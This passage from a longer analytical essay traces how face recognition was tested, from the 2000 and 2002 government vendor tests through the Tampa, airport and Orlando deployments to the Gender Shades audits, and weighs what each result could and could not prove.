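The vendor would have been judging its own product, but its complaint was partly fair, since an engineer who doesn't know a product can easily set it up badly. For the 2000 test, the sponsors published their plan beforehand and had each vendor run its own machine while officials watched, so a vendor could no longer blame a poor result on the operator.

### The test of 2000

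The sponsors announced the Face Recognition Vendor Test on 11 February 2000 and wrote to 24 companies. Anyone selling a system in the United States could enter, without a fee or payment, if they accepted that the sponsors would publish the results and the system's price. Eight vendors had signed up by the deadline of 17 March, and four withdrew in the following week. One said its current product was not ready for such unconstrained conditions, one disagreed with the method, and one gave no reason. The fourth needed its staff for a government contract but soon returned. The five remaining vendors were Visionics, Lau Technologies and Miros (by then renamed eTrue) from the United States, C-VIS from Germany and Banque-Tec from Australia.

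Each firm had a week at a Navy base in Indiana. For the technology evaluation, it received 13,872 photographs and had 72 hours to compare every one with every other, a total of more than 192 million comparisons. Officials then wiped the firm's disk. With scores for every pair, the testers could select the pairs they needed for separate experiments on factors such as lighting, distance and head angle, without asking the vendors to run anything again.

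The systems worked well on faces turned up to 25 degrees from the camera and badly on faces turned more than 40 degrees. The time between photographs was a bigger problem. In three experiments with new photographs taken at least a year after the stored ones, the best score for ranking the right person first was between 35% and 55%, depending on the lighting in the stored photographs.

The firms also took part in a limited scenario evaluation of entry to a building. Three volunteers in matching lab coats walked up to each system or stood in front of it, moving in time to a metronome so that every firm faced the same behaviour. In one version, the system had to recognise them from badge photographs taken elsewhere with a different camera. In the other, it used photographs the vendor took on the spot with its own equipment. Each system had 52 verification attempts and 52 identification attempts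 in each version, excluding a few attempts to fool it with a photograph. Visionics counted the correct matches in the published tables, and Blackburn and colleagues printed its count with the other vendors' replies.

| Correct matches out of 52 | Visionics | Lau | C-VIS | Miros | Banque-Tec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old badge photographs, verification | 33 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Old badge photographs, identification | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
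| New photographs, verification | 45 | 49 | 41 | 40 | 13 |
| New photographs, identification | 30 | 49 | 48 | 41 | 13 |

Lau's system was right 49 times out of 52 with photographs it had just taken, and never with the old ones. Blackburn and colleagues advised buyers to photograph people with the system itself, in the place where they would use it. An employer can do that with its staff. Police looking for a wanted person usually have only a photograph that somebody else took years ago, so the first two rows are closer to their work. The test had only three volunteers, though, so the exact numbers don't mean much.

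### Six ways to report an unfinished test

Only Visionics, Lau and C-VIS finished the technology evaluation. When the 72 hours ran out, Banque-Tec had processed about 9,000 photographs and Miros about 4,000. The only experiment that all five firms completed compared film photographs with digital ones. Blackburn and colleagues considered six ways of reporting the incomplete results.

| Option | Verdict |
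|---|---|
| Publish only the experiment that all five finished | Rejected, because one experiment could not describe what the systems could do |
| Publish every experiment, showing whichever firms finished it | Rejected, because the two slow firms might have gained by spending longer on each comparison |
| Shrink every experiment to the photographs that all five had processed | Rejected for the same reason |
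| Show full results for three firms and partial results for the other two | Rejected for the same reason |
| Fill the gaps with random scores, or with each firm's worst score | Rejected, because the two firms' results would have been "horrendous" |
| Show three firms and leave out the other two | Chosen as the only option fair to those who had finished and those who had not |

The sponsors admitted that their data did not support the suspicion behind the three middle rejections. They wanted to keep that argument out of the discussion of the results. This is a weak reason for withholding data, since they could have published the partial results with a warning. But the suspicion was reasonable. Visionics wrote that it had used a fast setting, finished in two days, and would have scored better in a slower "intensive" mode. If extra time improves accuracy, ranking firms that met the deadline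 alongside firms that missed it is unfair to those that met it.

Michael Kuperstein, eTrue's chairman, made the opposite complaint. He wrote that the testers had set the workload by the speed of a "homegrown" algorithm, so the test mostly measured the accuracy of fast software. A slow program that made a tenth as many errors would never have appeared in the results. He added that most customers only need one comparison in under a second. When eTrue asked for its partial results, the testers replied that the firm had covered tens of test photographs and the experiments needed hundreds. eTrue never learned how accurate its software had been.

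Kuperstein was right about what the test measured, though he gave no evidence that eTrue's software was one of these slow but accurate programs. His firm had no accuracy result, rather than a poor one, but that would have been enough to lose a sale under a rule that requires proof before use.

### How vendors contested the results

The vendor that objected most was the first to sign up. The next day, its representative announced on a public mailing list that the firm was entering "provisionally", provided the test was hard enough, because he thought the FERET evaluations had been too easy. A few weeks later he complained that firms from those evaluations would have an unfair advantage because they had already seen some of the photographs. The sponsors answered that no vendor had taken part in FERET's evaluations, that nobody outside had received those photographs, and that he had once been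 given the development set, like everyone else.

He then made a better point by asking why the sponsors were testing accuracy on stored images separately from performance with live people, when a buyer would want to know how accurate the system was in real use. The firm withdrew a week before the detailed test plan came out. It wanted a narrower test that simply ranked the products. The sponsors refused because such a ranking would help only buyers whose plans happened to match the test.

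The firm also sent its withdrawal letter to the other vendors, while the sponsors replied only to the firm. It looked to the others as though a competitor had attacked the test and the government had no answer. Two more vendors withdrew within 36 hours, and Blackburn and colleagues thought the letter might have contributed. They concluded that all such discussions should be public.

Visionics stayed in the testing and claimed victory. In its reply, it ranked itself first in six of the seven categories of the technology evaluation and averaged the verification rates at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

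| Experiment | Visionics | Lau | C-VIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film and digital photographs | 96.5% | 88% | 33.5% |
| Facial expression | 92.5% | 72% | 21% |
| Image resolution | 90.5% | 67% | 17% |
| Lighting | 71% | 55% | 11% |
| Photographs taken at different times | 32% | 22% | 2% |
| Head angle | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Distance from the camera | 12% | 12% | 1% |

Visionics was clearly the strongest of the three. But on head angle it came first by finding only 12% of genuine matches, which means it missed about seven in eight. A buyer can't tell from a ranking alone whether even the best product is good enough.

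Distance was the only category in which Visionics ranked itself second. The pictures were video frames of people walking towards a consumer camcorder, which the testers likened to cheap surveillance in lobbies and convenience stores. Visionics called its weak results "anomalies". It attributed them to entering software designed for searching databases, which it said assumes that each picture contains one real face and can mistake part of a poor image for that face. It said its surveillance product looked for several faces in each frame and could use movement to find them.

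That may well be true, but Visionics gave no figures for the surveillance product and said only that it was confident the product would have done better. The explanation was a reason to doubt that the 12% applied to that product, but it was not evidence that the product worked. Visionics did use its surveillance software in the building-entry test, and it blamed the slow responses on the software not being meant for doors. Tampa's police began using Visionics software a few months after the results came out.

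The other firms also presented measures that favored them. Lau charted average response times, and C-VIS charted the number of faces each system had captured. Lau also suggested that most of its rivals had used extra lights while it had not, but the sponsors added a correction saying that no firm had used them. C-VIS did acknowledge the limits of the whole industry. It wrote that when the stored pictures came from a different camera and place, the results suggested that fully automatic products were not yet commercially viable. Even the best system had verified only about half of people in such conditions, at a false alarm rate of 10%.

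The sponsors had expected vendors to advertise their scores. The entry form required any firm that did so to state that the results were not a government endorsement and to link to the full report. A vendor could still advertise only its best score, but the link made it easier for customers to find the others.

### The test of 2002

After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the USA Patriot Act, which required NIST to measure the accuracy of biometric technologies, particularly for visa applicants. NIST responded to this requirement for face recognition with the 2002 vendor test. This time firms could enter mature prototypes as well as products on sale. The published results cover ten firms, although there were fourteen participants in August 2002, according to a notice on the test's website reprinted by Phillips and colleagues.

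Eight of the ten took the main test, which used 121,589 photographs of 37,437 people who had applied for American visas in Mexico. The systems had 11 days to make about 15 billion comparisons. The photographs were good, with plain backgrounds and people facing the camera. The two best systems in this test achieved the 90% verification rate mentioned earlier, at a false accept rate of 1%. The worst system's verification rate was 34%. On comparable experiments, the error rate had fallen by about half in two years.

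A smaller test used more varied pictures. When both photographs were taken indoors on the same day, the best system verified 95% of people. When the second was taken outdoors that day, the best result was 54%, and Phillips and colleagues put outdoor performance at about 50%. Ordinary changes in indoor lighting made little difference to the best systems, so daylight and changing backgrounds seem to have caused the drop.

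Searches were also less accurate in larger databases. The best system ranked the right person first in 85% of searches of a database of 800 people, but in only 73% of searches of all 37,437. Accuracy fell by two or three percentage points each time the database doubled. It also fell as watch lists grew. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the best system detected and identified 77% of listed people when the list had 25 names and 56% when it had 3,000. A longer list makes each passer-by more likely to resemble somebody on it, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and the system then misses more of the people on the list. Phillips and colleagues advised keeping watch lists as short as possible.

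Performance also fell by about five points for each year between the two photographs. Phillips and colleagues repeated the verification test on twelve separate groups of 3,000 people to see how much a result depended on who was in the database. If the results had varied widely between groups, the test would have been a poor guide to how a system would do with a new population.

Identix, which now owned the Visionics software, wrote that the test had validated face recognition for national identity systems, but the figures for database size suggest otherwise. If the same decline in accuracy had continued up to a database of 10 million people, the best system would have put the right person first only about half the time. Identix's suggestion that faces could usefully supplement fingerprints was better supported. At a false accept rate of around 1%, the best face systems performed about as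 well as single-fingerprint matching with 1998 technology, though fingerprints did better at stricter settings.

Eyematic, one of the top three in the main test, questioned how relevant a good score on such controlled photographs was to surveillance or access control. It proposed giving vendors a sample of the test data for a limited time beforehand so they could tune their systems as they would for a real customer. This would make the test more realistic but weaken the protection that sequestered data provides. A reasonable compromise would be to let vendors tune on photographs from the same cameras but of different people.

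The fairness of the time limit was disputed again. The testers had tried a technique that converts a picture of a turned face into a front view, and it raised Identix's identification rate on faces turned left or right from 26% to 84%. IconQuest, the one firm whose software did not benefit, objected that the testers had supplied the converted pictures without counting the conversion time, although every firm was working to a deadline. It also noted that the technique made results worse on faces that were already facing forward. The conversion time matters to a buyer who needs quick answers, but much less to one who can convert the stored photographs in advance.

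### Who was harder to recognise

The 2002 test was the first in the series to break down results by age and sex. On average, the top three systems correctly identified 62% of people aged 18 to 22 and 74% of those aged 38 to 42.

Men were easier to recognise than women, but the published figures conflict. In their summary, Phillips and colleagues write that the top systems' identification rates were six to nine points higher for men, but they then give the best system's rates as 78% for men and 79% for women. The 79% is almost certainly a mistake, because in their full report every system had a higher identification rate for men. It is probably a misprint for 69%, which would make the gap nine points. It would also fit the best system's overall rate of 73%, since the database had almost equal numbers of men and women.

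The difference in accuracy between men and women persisted when the testers repeated the identification experiment on the twelve smaller groups and when they balanced the database by age and sex. It was smaller among older people. The testers did not know the cause, but suggested that facial hair might make men easier to identify or that women's appearance might vary more from day to day. They also had no control over the photographs that vendors had used to train their software.

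Phillips and colleagues could not study race properly, because nearly everyone in the database was Mexican. A group of 629 people born in China seemed easier to recognise, but it was too small for a detailed analysis. NIST did not publish a large study of demographic differences until 2019. Phillips and colleagues recommended that buyers estimate a system's performance for the population on which they meant to use it. For example, a single accuracy figure would have been too optimistic for a university where most people were about 20.

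### Why neither report was a buyer's guide

Both teams warned readers not to use their reports as a buyer's guide. Blackburn and colleagues wrote that readers should not just pick the best system from a chart, since some of the experiments might have nothing to do with their problem. Phillips and colleagues saw their test as a way to find out whether the technology might meet a buyer's needs and which products deserved a scenario evaluation.

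A technology evaluation is better at ruling products out than at proving that they will work. A city planning street cameras in 2003 could see that even the best system missed nearly half of people photographed outdoors, although they had faced the camera and the stored picture was from the same day. Unless a vendor could produce better evidence, that was a good reason not to buy. The 90% result indoors was much weaker evidence that a product would work, because it came from people who had posed for a visa. An office worker hurrying past a camera at the door gives the software a worse picture. The test also left out the staff who would have to deal with the false alarms.

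The testers also did not set a pass mark. Phillips and colleagues told buyers to decide on their own minimum accuracy. The right minimum depends on the consequences of a false match and of a missed match, which differ from one buyer to another. An airline checking passengers at a gate and a police force scanning a crowd could reasonably make different decisions based on the same result.

Castro proposed that the federal government set performance standards for what it buys, which would add the missing pass mark. A pass mark would have been useful in 2002, when the eight systems ranged from 34% to 90% on the same photographs. The ACLU of Missouri's warning would still apply, because a product that passed on visa photographs could fail on a street.

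Voluntary entry also limited what the tests could show. The sponsors of the 2000 test wrote to 24 companies and got accuracy results for three. A vendor that expected to do badly could choose not to enter, and buyers would then see no result rather than a bad one. An agency could solve this for its own purchases by refusing to consider any product without a test result, which would put a burden of production on vendors.

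### From occasional contests to continuous testing

NIST now tests algorithms continuously. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers against images it withholds from them. They no longer have to bring a machine to a Navy base, and a firm that misses one round can submit again later. In 2023 NIST split the programme in two. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers verification and identification. The Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyses a face without identifying the person, for example to estimate age or judge whether a photograph is good enough to use.

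The best results have improved greatly. In 2002, the best system failed to rank the right person first in 27% of searches of a gallery of 37,437 people. Kim and colleagues' figure is 0.13%, from a gallery more than 300 times as large. The comparison is rough because the photographs were different, but that difference is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Continuous testing lets developers who submit repeatedly learn from each score what works on NIST's images, even though they never see the images, so NIST limits how often they may submit. A buyer also has to check that the version on sale is the one that earned the score. The 2000 test avoided that problem by accepting only products already on the market, but this excluded newer software. FRTE is still a technology evaluation, so a police force that buys the top-ranked algorithm must arrange the other two stages itself, with its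 own cameras, its watch list and the officers who will respond to the alerts.

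## Whether the first deployments worked

Tampa first tried face recognition on a crowd in January 2001, several airports tested it in 2002, and Orlando tried much newer software starting in 2017. Vendors usually lent the equipment. None of the published terms for these trials included a pass mark, and much of what the public learned came from records requests.

| Trial | Terms | How the public learned of the results |
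|---|---|---|
| Super Bowl, Tampa, January 2001 | Loan from Viisage | A newspaper report and police statements |
| Ybor City, Tampa, 2001–2003 | Free for a year, then $30,000 | A records request and police statements |
| Palm Beach airport, 2002 | Free loan, with a purchase price of about $360,000 | A records request |
| Logan airport, Boston, 2002 | 90-day test, then a decision on whether to keep it | A records request, a year after the report |
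| Orlando, 2017–2019 | Free from Amazon, with a nondisclosure agreement | Records requests and press interviews |

### Tampa's football crowd

At Super Bowl XXXV, cameras at the turnstiles compared fans with a database of known criminals and flagged 19 people, all of them petty criminals according to the police. *Biometrics Used to Detect Criminals at Super Bowl* (Chachere, 2001) reports that officers did not detain or question any of them, because the department considered it an experiment. Police spokesman Joe Durkin still said the matches had confirmed suspicions that such criminals would come to prey on the public.

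Nobody checked whether the 19 people matched at the Super Bowl were the people in the database, so the matches could not be confirmed. Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl* puts the crowd at 72,000. With that many faces, a false alarm rate below 0.03% would be enough to produce 19 matches even if no criminal had come to the game. The same system also ran that week in Ybor City, Tampa's nightlife district, and found nobody among crowds in the hundreds of thousands.

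Signs at the stadium mentioned video surveillance, but the public learned about the face recognition from the *St. Petersburg Times*. The city council then turned down the ACLU's request for a public hearing.

### Ybor City

In June 2001 the council and the mayor approved a second system for Ybor City, this time from Visionics, to compare faces from 36 existing police cameras with a database of wanted people. Visionics declined to disclose the contract's value, according to Washington Technology's *Tampa Police Award Deal for Facial ID System* (2001). Later accounts differ on the terms. The Christian Science Monitor's *Smile, you're on police camera* reported that the city could use the software free for a year, after which it would cost $30,000. Washington Technology's *Tampa, Fla., police to phase out facial recognition software* (2003) gives $30,000 as the value of the initial contract,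 while Gates's *The Tampa “Smart CCTV” Experiment* (2010) describes a two-year free trial. The accounts are compatible if $30,000 was the price of continuing and Visionics never collected it.

To protect privacy, the published conditions required the police to put up signs, keep only images of known offenders, and discard the faces of passers-by who did not match. Stanley and Steinhardt found that the department's own guidelines were looser, since they also let officers add images of anyone from whom the police might gather "valuable intelligence". None of the published conditions concerned accuracy, although a government test published months earlier had found that Visionics software recognised few people at a distance. Gates adds that several council members seem not to have fully understood what they had approved.

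Detective Bill Todd, who had introduced the technology to Tampa, came closest to setting a standard for success. Asked what would happen if the experiment led to no arrests, he told the *Monitor* that the police would "probably not continue to use it".

The ACLU of Florida requested the records on 2 August 2001, wrote twice more, and received the operators' logs on 4 December. The logs begin on 12 July. Over four days that month, operators recorded 14 alarms, all of them false. In two cases the software had matched a man with a woman, and in three more the two people obviously differed in age, weight or some other feature. For the rest, the operator wrote only "not subject" or something similar.

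The log sheets are blank after 20 July. Stanley and Steinhardt give two possible explanations, based on conversations with the police. The department may have raised the match threshold to reduce false alarms, which would also have increased misses. Or the operators may have decided to record only genuine matches, of which there were none. Both may be true. If operators did stop recording false alarms, the system may have continued to produce them despite the blank sheets.

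The logs also don't record how many faces the software examined. A reporter who visited in July watched the operator capture 457 faces on a night when Ybor City typically drew about 125,000 people. The operator had to zoom in on each face by hand, so the software examined roughly one visitor in 270. If 10 people from the database had been in the crowd every night and the operator had picked faces at random, the operator would have captured one of the 10 about once every 27 nights. Even perfect software might easily have found nobody in the month the logs cover.

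This defends the software better than Visionics' suggestion that no criminal had been there, but it doesn't justify the system Tampa was using. A city looking for wanted people in a crowd gains little from software that examines fewer than 1% of the people there.

The last log sheet is dated 11 August, and the police later confirmed that they had taken the system out of service then. Todd said that the department had to train new officers because of a reorganisation of police districts, and that it planned to start again. Stanley and Steinhardt doubted that the police would have left a valuable tool idle for so long for that reason. They had no direct evidence of another motive, but according to Krause, in *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System*, the police still had not explained the four idle months when the trial ended in 2003.

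By May 2002 the system had been installed for almost a year without one correct identification. Under Todd's informal test, the city should have removed it. But Security Sales & Integration's *Ybor City Surveillance Cameras Yielding No Arrests* (2002) reported that police officials would recommend keeping it when the council reviewed the project. That year the city got an upgrade that worked better in low light and could scan from six cameras at once instead of one. Another year passed without a match, which is harder to explain by a shortage of captured faces, though nobody published how many faces the system captured.

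The police stopped using the face recognition software in August 2003. Captain Bob Guidara said it had "proven not to have any benefit to us", and Durkin said they dropped it because of the lack of arrests, not because of privacy concerns. They kept the ordinary cameras because officers watching them had made several arrests for drug dealing, fights and similar offences.

Guidara also said that the software had identified about 80% of people in a controlled test in which the police added volunteers to the database and sent them to Ybor City. Asked why it had found nobody in two years of use, Guidara said, "That's a good question," and referred the reporter to the manufacturer. One likely reason is that the wanted people may not have been in Ybor City, whereas the volunteers certainly were. The volunteers' photographs were probably also more recent than many of the mug shots. Without the number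 of volunteers, the threshold or the false alarm rate, the 80% figure is weak evidence of how well the software worked.

Virginia Beach, the only other American city using such cameras on its streets at the time, funded and supervised its system but still had no agreed pass mark for it. The city spent $200,000, three-quarters of it from a grant, held public forums, and appointed an independent audit group whose members could enter the control room unannounced. Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd* reports that after a year the system had led to no arrests. The police had sent officers after a match only twice; one person disappeared into the crowd, and the other was not the wanted felon. The deputy chief, Gregory Mullen, said that "the system works" because it could capture images and match them with the database. An ACLU press release records that Kent Willis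 of the ACLU of Virginia asked what it would take for the police to conclude that they were wasting money.

### Airports that used volunteers

Airports avoided one of Tampa's problems by enrolling their own employees and sending them past the cameras, so they knew how many matches the system should make. Cox News Service's *Airport's cameras to scan for suspects* reported that Visionics offered Palm Beach International Airport a 30-day loan of the system. If the airport bought it, the article said, it would probably pay $60,000 a camera for each of its six metal detectors.

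The trial began in March 2002 and lasted eight weeks. Palm Beach County Department of Airports' *Facial Recognition System Test (Phase I) Summary* (2002) covers the first four weeks. Staff put photographs of 15 volunteers in a database of 250 pictures and compared the results with the manufacturer's advertised specifications, though the summary doesn't state a minimum detection rate. Of 958 attempts to match the volunteers, 455 (47%) succeeded. Glasses, head movement, and turning the face 15 to 30 degrees from the camera all interfered with matching.

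The system also raised 1,081 false alarms, or two to three an hour. It raised 2,374 correct ones, more than the number of successful matches because one person walking through could set off several alarms. About 69% of the alarms were correct, but that share was high because 15 volunteers from the database walked through repeatedly. Without them, and with hardly any wanted people among some 5,000 passengers and staff a day, nearly every alarm would have been false.

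Visionics blamed the airport's poor lighting. Its spokesman, Meir Kahtan, said the same technology had succeeded more than 90% of the time at Logan and Dallas-Fort Worth airports and 80% of the time in Fresno, California, according to Gay (2002), *Machines at an airport fail face-recognition test*. The lighting probably mattered, since the county found that the system needed about 250 lux of directional light. But a buyer needs a system that works at its checkpoint, or a price that includes the necessary lighting. The airport's director, Bruce Pelly, called the results "not satisfactory" and said the second phase had produced similar ones. He thought Boston had done better because employees there looked into the cameras. The airport decided not to adopt the system, according to The Register's *Face recognition kit fails in Fla airport*.

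Boston's results were worse than Visionics had suggested. Logan Airport, where 10 of the 19 hijackers of September 2001 had boarded, tested systems from Visionics and Viisage between January and April 2002. Forty employees volunteered, and the systems scanned everyone passing two checkpoints. According to *Airport anti-terror systems flub tests* (Willing, 2003), the systems detected the volunteers 153 times and missed them 96 times, a success rate of 61%.

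That figure combines two vendors, so it does not strictly disprove Visionics' claim of more than 90%. If each system had faced half the attempts, Visionics could have exceeded 90% if Viisage had managed only about a third. But Kahtan, by then speaking for Identix, into which Visionics had merged, did not make that argument. He told Willing that the test was not a fair measure, because the technology was better suited to comparing one person with one passport or licence. In Berinato's *Disappointment with the performance of facial recognition technology*, he also describes the trial as a check on whether face recognition was logistically possible at an airport, rather than a test of accuracy. But in May 2002 he had used Logan's accuracy to defend the product.

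Accounts of the false alarms at Logan seem to conflict. The independent contractor who wrote the airport's report called them "excessive", while Kiosk Marketplace's *ACLU* (2003), summarising the *Boston Globe*, gives only three false matches. Berinato reports false identification rates of about 1% for the human operators and 50% for the software. The three false matches may therefore be the errors left after operators checked the alarms. If so, people could clear most false alarms, as Visionics said, but not "easily". The contractor found the work so taxing that each workstation needed at least two people.

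The contractor finished the report in July 2002. The Massachusetts Port Authority, which runs the airport, at first refused to release it because it contained sensitive security information. It released the report after the federal Transportation Security Administration approved, and the ACLU published the findings in September 2003. By then Viisage had a new chief executive, Bernard Bailey, who said airports were not the best use of the technology and that the hype had "got way ahead of the capabilities of it".

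### What the results prove

The Tampa logs show that the software raised at least 14 false alarms and the police recorded no correct ones. Nobody can calculate a miss rate from the logs, because nobody knows how many wanted people walked past the cameras. If the threshold changed, the July alarms and the blank August sheets also came from systems with different settings.

The airports' results are better evidence because the testers knew whom the systems should have found, but few people took part. Palm Beach's 958 attempts came from 15 volunteers, and the system may have recognised some of them nearly every time and others hardly ever. In the worst case, where it always recognised some and never recognised others, 958 attempts would be no more informative than 15. The margin of error on a success rate near 50% is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of independent attempts. For 15 people,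 that is about 26 percentage points either way, so the true rate in those conditions could be from 21% to 73%. For Logan's 40 volunteers, the margin is about 16 points, so the range is 45% to 77%.

These trials were therefore too small to measure accuracy precisely, but large enough to show that a 90% success rate in those conditions was very unlikely. The results were probably also better than the technology would achieve in real use, because the volunteers were not trying to avoid the cameras and their photographs were good. At Logan, the testers replaced their first set of photographs with a better one because blurred images were distorting the results. That was reasonable for testing the software, but an airport looking for terrorists may have only blurred photographs.

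Charles Wilson, a NIST scientist who had worked on the 2002 vendor test, told Berinato that the systems had performed as one should expect with uneven lighting and cameras mounted high above the ground. He asked why people kept spending money on airport trials that gave similar results. The trials did provide information that laboratory tests could not, such as Logan's estimate of how many staff were needed to handle the alarms.

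Visionics accused the ACLU of releasing results selectively. The ACLU chose which agencies to ask and had a cause to promote, but it posted all the performance data it had obtained, including several laboratory tests. Steinhardt also invited Visionics to publish any independent findings from the other airports. Visionics had answered Palm Beach's counts with percentages for those airports, but hadn't given the number of volunteers, attempts or false alarms behind them. Logan's counts weakened the company's position when they came out.

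Relying on records requests also left gaps, because how much the public knew about a trial depended on the local records law and on whether anyone asked. Palm Beach answered the ACLU's written request in five days, Tampa took four months, and Massachusetts at first refused. The Transportation Security Administration had tested other airport security technology and published none of the results.

A supporter could also say that matches are the wrong measure, because cameras may deter criminals without identifying any. Todd had said that Tampa's system would "send a message" about safety in Ybor City. In Newham, the London borough that had used Visionics software since 1998, the security chief wanted criminals to think they were more likely to be caught. Stanley and Steinhardt replied that such a deterrent relies on hiding the software's failures from the public, and that criminals would go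 elsewhere. Deterrence is possible, but without further evidence supporters could call a system a success whether or not it caught anyone. To show that it deterred crime, they would need crime figures from before and after the installation, preferably with a similar district for comparison.

### What a better trial would have needed

A trial that could show whether the system worked would have used volunteers, as the airports did, but on the street in Tampa. It would have needed at least 100 volunteers, for a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and preferably 400, for about 5. They should have walked through the district on ordinary nights, some wearing hats or glasses and some with friends, without looking for the cameras. Some of their photographs should have been several years old, like many of those on a real watch list. The operators should not have known who the volunteers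 were or when they were coming.

The police would also have had to fix the threshold at the start, or record every change to it. For each alarm, they would have had to record the time, the score, the operator's decision and the outcome. They also needed to count the faces the software examined and estimate how many people passed the cameras. Those two numbers would have helped them distinguish between cases where the software had failed to recognise wanted people and cases where it had not examined their faces. Tampa's logs cannot be used to make that distinction.

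Finally, the city should have published a pass mark before switching the system on. It might have required the system to find 80% of volunteers with no more than one false alarm an hour. Palm Beach's system would have failed on both counts. Another city could reasonably have chosen different numbers, but only before the vendor or the ACLU knew which numbers would suit its case. Someone other than the vendor and the police should have kept the results and published them on a fixed date.

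Such a test would have cost more than a free loan of the system, and some opponents would have rejected it, however well designed, because it scanned members of the public as they passed. Still, the expensive parts were already in place. Palm Beach had volunteers and thousands of passengers a day, and Tampa had cameras, officers and two years to run a test.

### Amazon's pilots in Orlando

Sixteen years after Tampa's first cameras, Amazon offered to let Orlando test Rekognition, its image-recognition software, for free. The city signed a nondisclosure agreement and began a pilot in December 2017. Orlando Weekly's *Under Orlando's real-time surveillance partnership with Amazon, everyone's a suspect* describes a plan like the airport trials. Seven police officers volunteered as targets and walked past eight cameras, and the software was supposed to send an email when it recognised one.

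The public learned of the programme in May 2018, when the ACLU released records it had obtained, including those in ACLU of Northern California's *Emails Show How Amazon is Selling Facial Recognition System to Law Enforcement*. Orlando's police chief, John Mina, at first insisted that all the cameras were at police headquarters, but acknowledged a day later that three were downtown and one was at a community recreation centre. Mina had endorsed the programme in a statement on Amazon's website, but told a newspaper, "We don't even know if the product works."

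The city held the trial to learn whether Rekognition could "reliably identify" people in view of particular cameras, according to an official statement quoted by Privacy SOS, a site that campaigns on surveillance. The trial could not answer that question. The statement gave no figure for "reliably", and when the city extended the pilot by nine months in October 2018, police officials said the testing parameters would stay the same, WUSF (2018) reported.

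Accounts of the Orlando results conflict. In February 2018 an Amazon employee wrote to the police that the system was working and had produced "positive hits, and some missed faces", according to Biometric Update's *Documents suggest Orlando police facial recognition pilot training and communication inadequate*. But during the second pilot the city's chief information officer, Rosa Akhtarkhavari, told Orlando Weekly, "We've never gotten to the point to test images." Perhaps the early hits came from informal trial runs. Nobody published a count of the hits or misses.

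Much of the trouble was in getting usable images of faces to the software. The city lacked the bandwidth to run more than one camera at a time, and the video kept cutting out. Someone who helped with the installation said the downtown cameras were mounted so high that they mostly showed the tops of people's heads. Amazon offered to supply its own cameras, but the city declined.

Outsiders again had to ask for the records. *WIRED* magazine requested the city's emails with Amazon in September 2018 and had to follow up repeatedly. MuckRock's *Orlando facial recognition* (2018), which reproduces the correspondence, shows that the city released redacted emails but left out a system diagram that one of them mentioned. The city sent the diagram after the magazine noticed it was missing.

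Orlando ended the project in July 2019, saying it could not spare the resources to finish configuration and testing. Government Technology's *Orlando Police Halt Limited Testing of Amazon’s Rekognition* reports that the closing memo did not cover how the software had performed, and that the city did not grant an interview about its evaluation. The pilot shows that Orlando could not get the whole system running on its own cameras in 15 months, even with free help from Amazon's staff. But the city never properly tested whether the software could match faces, so the pilot doesn't support the claim by Matt Cagle, an ACLU lawyer, who congratulated the police on discovering that Amazon's technology "doesn't work".

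Cagle had made a stronger argument a year earlier, saying that the burden was on Orlando and Amazon to show that the technology worked. ITIF had complained that the ACLU was trying to stop a trial that might have supplied that proof. The city went ahead with the trial despite the ACLU's objections, but neither side had an accuracy figure when it ended.

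## Whose audit counts when outsiders find errors

Outsiders had already tested Rekognition by the time Orlando ended its pilot without an accuracy figure for the software. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM sold face analysis over the internet, so a researcher or campaigner could open a customer account, upload photographs for a small fee each and get results, without asking the vendor to take part. Raji and Fried call this a "black box" audit, in which an independent outsider tests a system without seeing how it works inside.

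In the government test of 2000, vendors read the plan in advance and ran their own machines. In later audits by outsiders, vendors learned how the test was designed only when they learned the results, and much of the argument that followed was about whether the outsiders had used the product properly.

### Guessing the gender of 1,270 legislators

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became interested in the subject when face software failed to detect her face until she put on a white mask. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. Each product had to classify the person in a photograph as a man or a woman, which is an easier task than recognition.

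The existing collections of test photographs were a poor guide to how well such products worked on different groups of people. NIST had released one in 2015 that was meant to be geographically diverse, yet almost 80% of the people in it had lighter skin. Only 22 of its 500 people (4.4%) were darker-skinned women, so a product could get all of them wrong and still score over 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of the seats and where the population was either mostly dark-skinned or mostly light-skinned. A dermatologist classified each person on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk. Of the 1,270 people, 45% were women and 46% had darker skin.

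| Share misclassified | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Microsoft could have advertised about 94% accuracy on this collection, even though its product misclassified the gender of one in five darker-skinned women. Random guessing would misclassify half of them. None of the three vendors had published its accuracy on the existing gender tests, and Face++'s terms of use disclaimed any warranty of accuracy.

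To check whether worse photographs of the African subjects explained the errors, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits had consistent lighting and poses and who included people of both skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so a perfect score on them is weak evidence. But about 154 were darker-skinned women, and a failure rate of nearly a quarter among them is hard to attribute to photo quality. Buolamwini and Gebru were more cautious about the cause, and thought that darker skin might go along with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the vendors' training photographs.

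### The second test

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to each of the three companies in December 2017 without naming the other two, and published them with all three names in February 2018. Security researchers often give software makers similar advance notice of a flaw so that they have time to fix it. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and Microsoft and Megvii did so after about six months.

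In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the new versions and added two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

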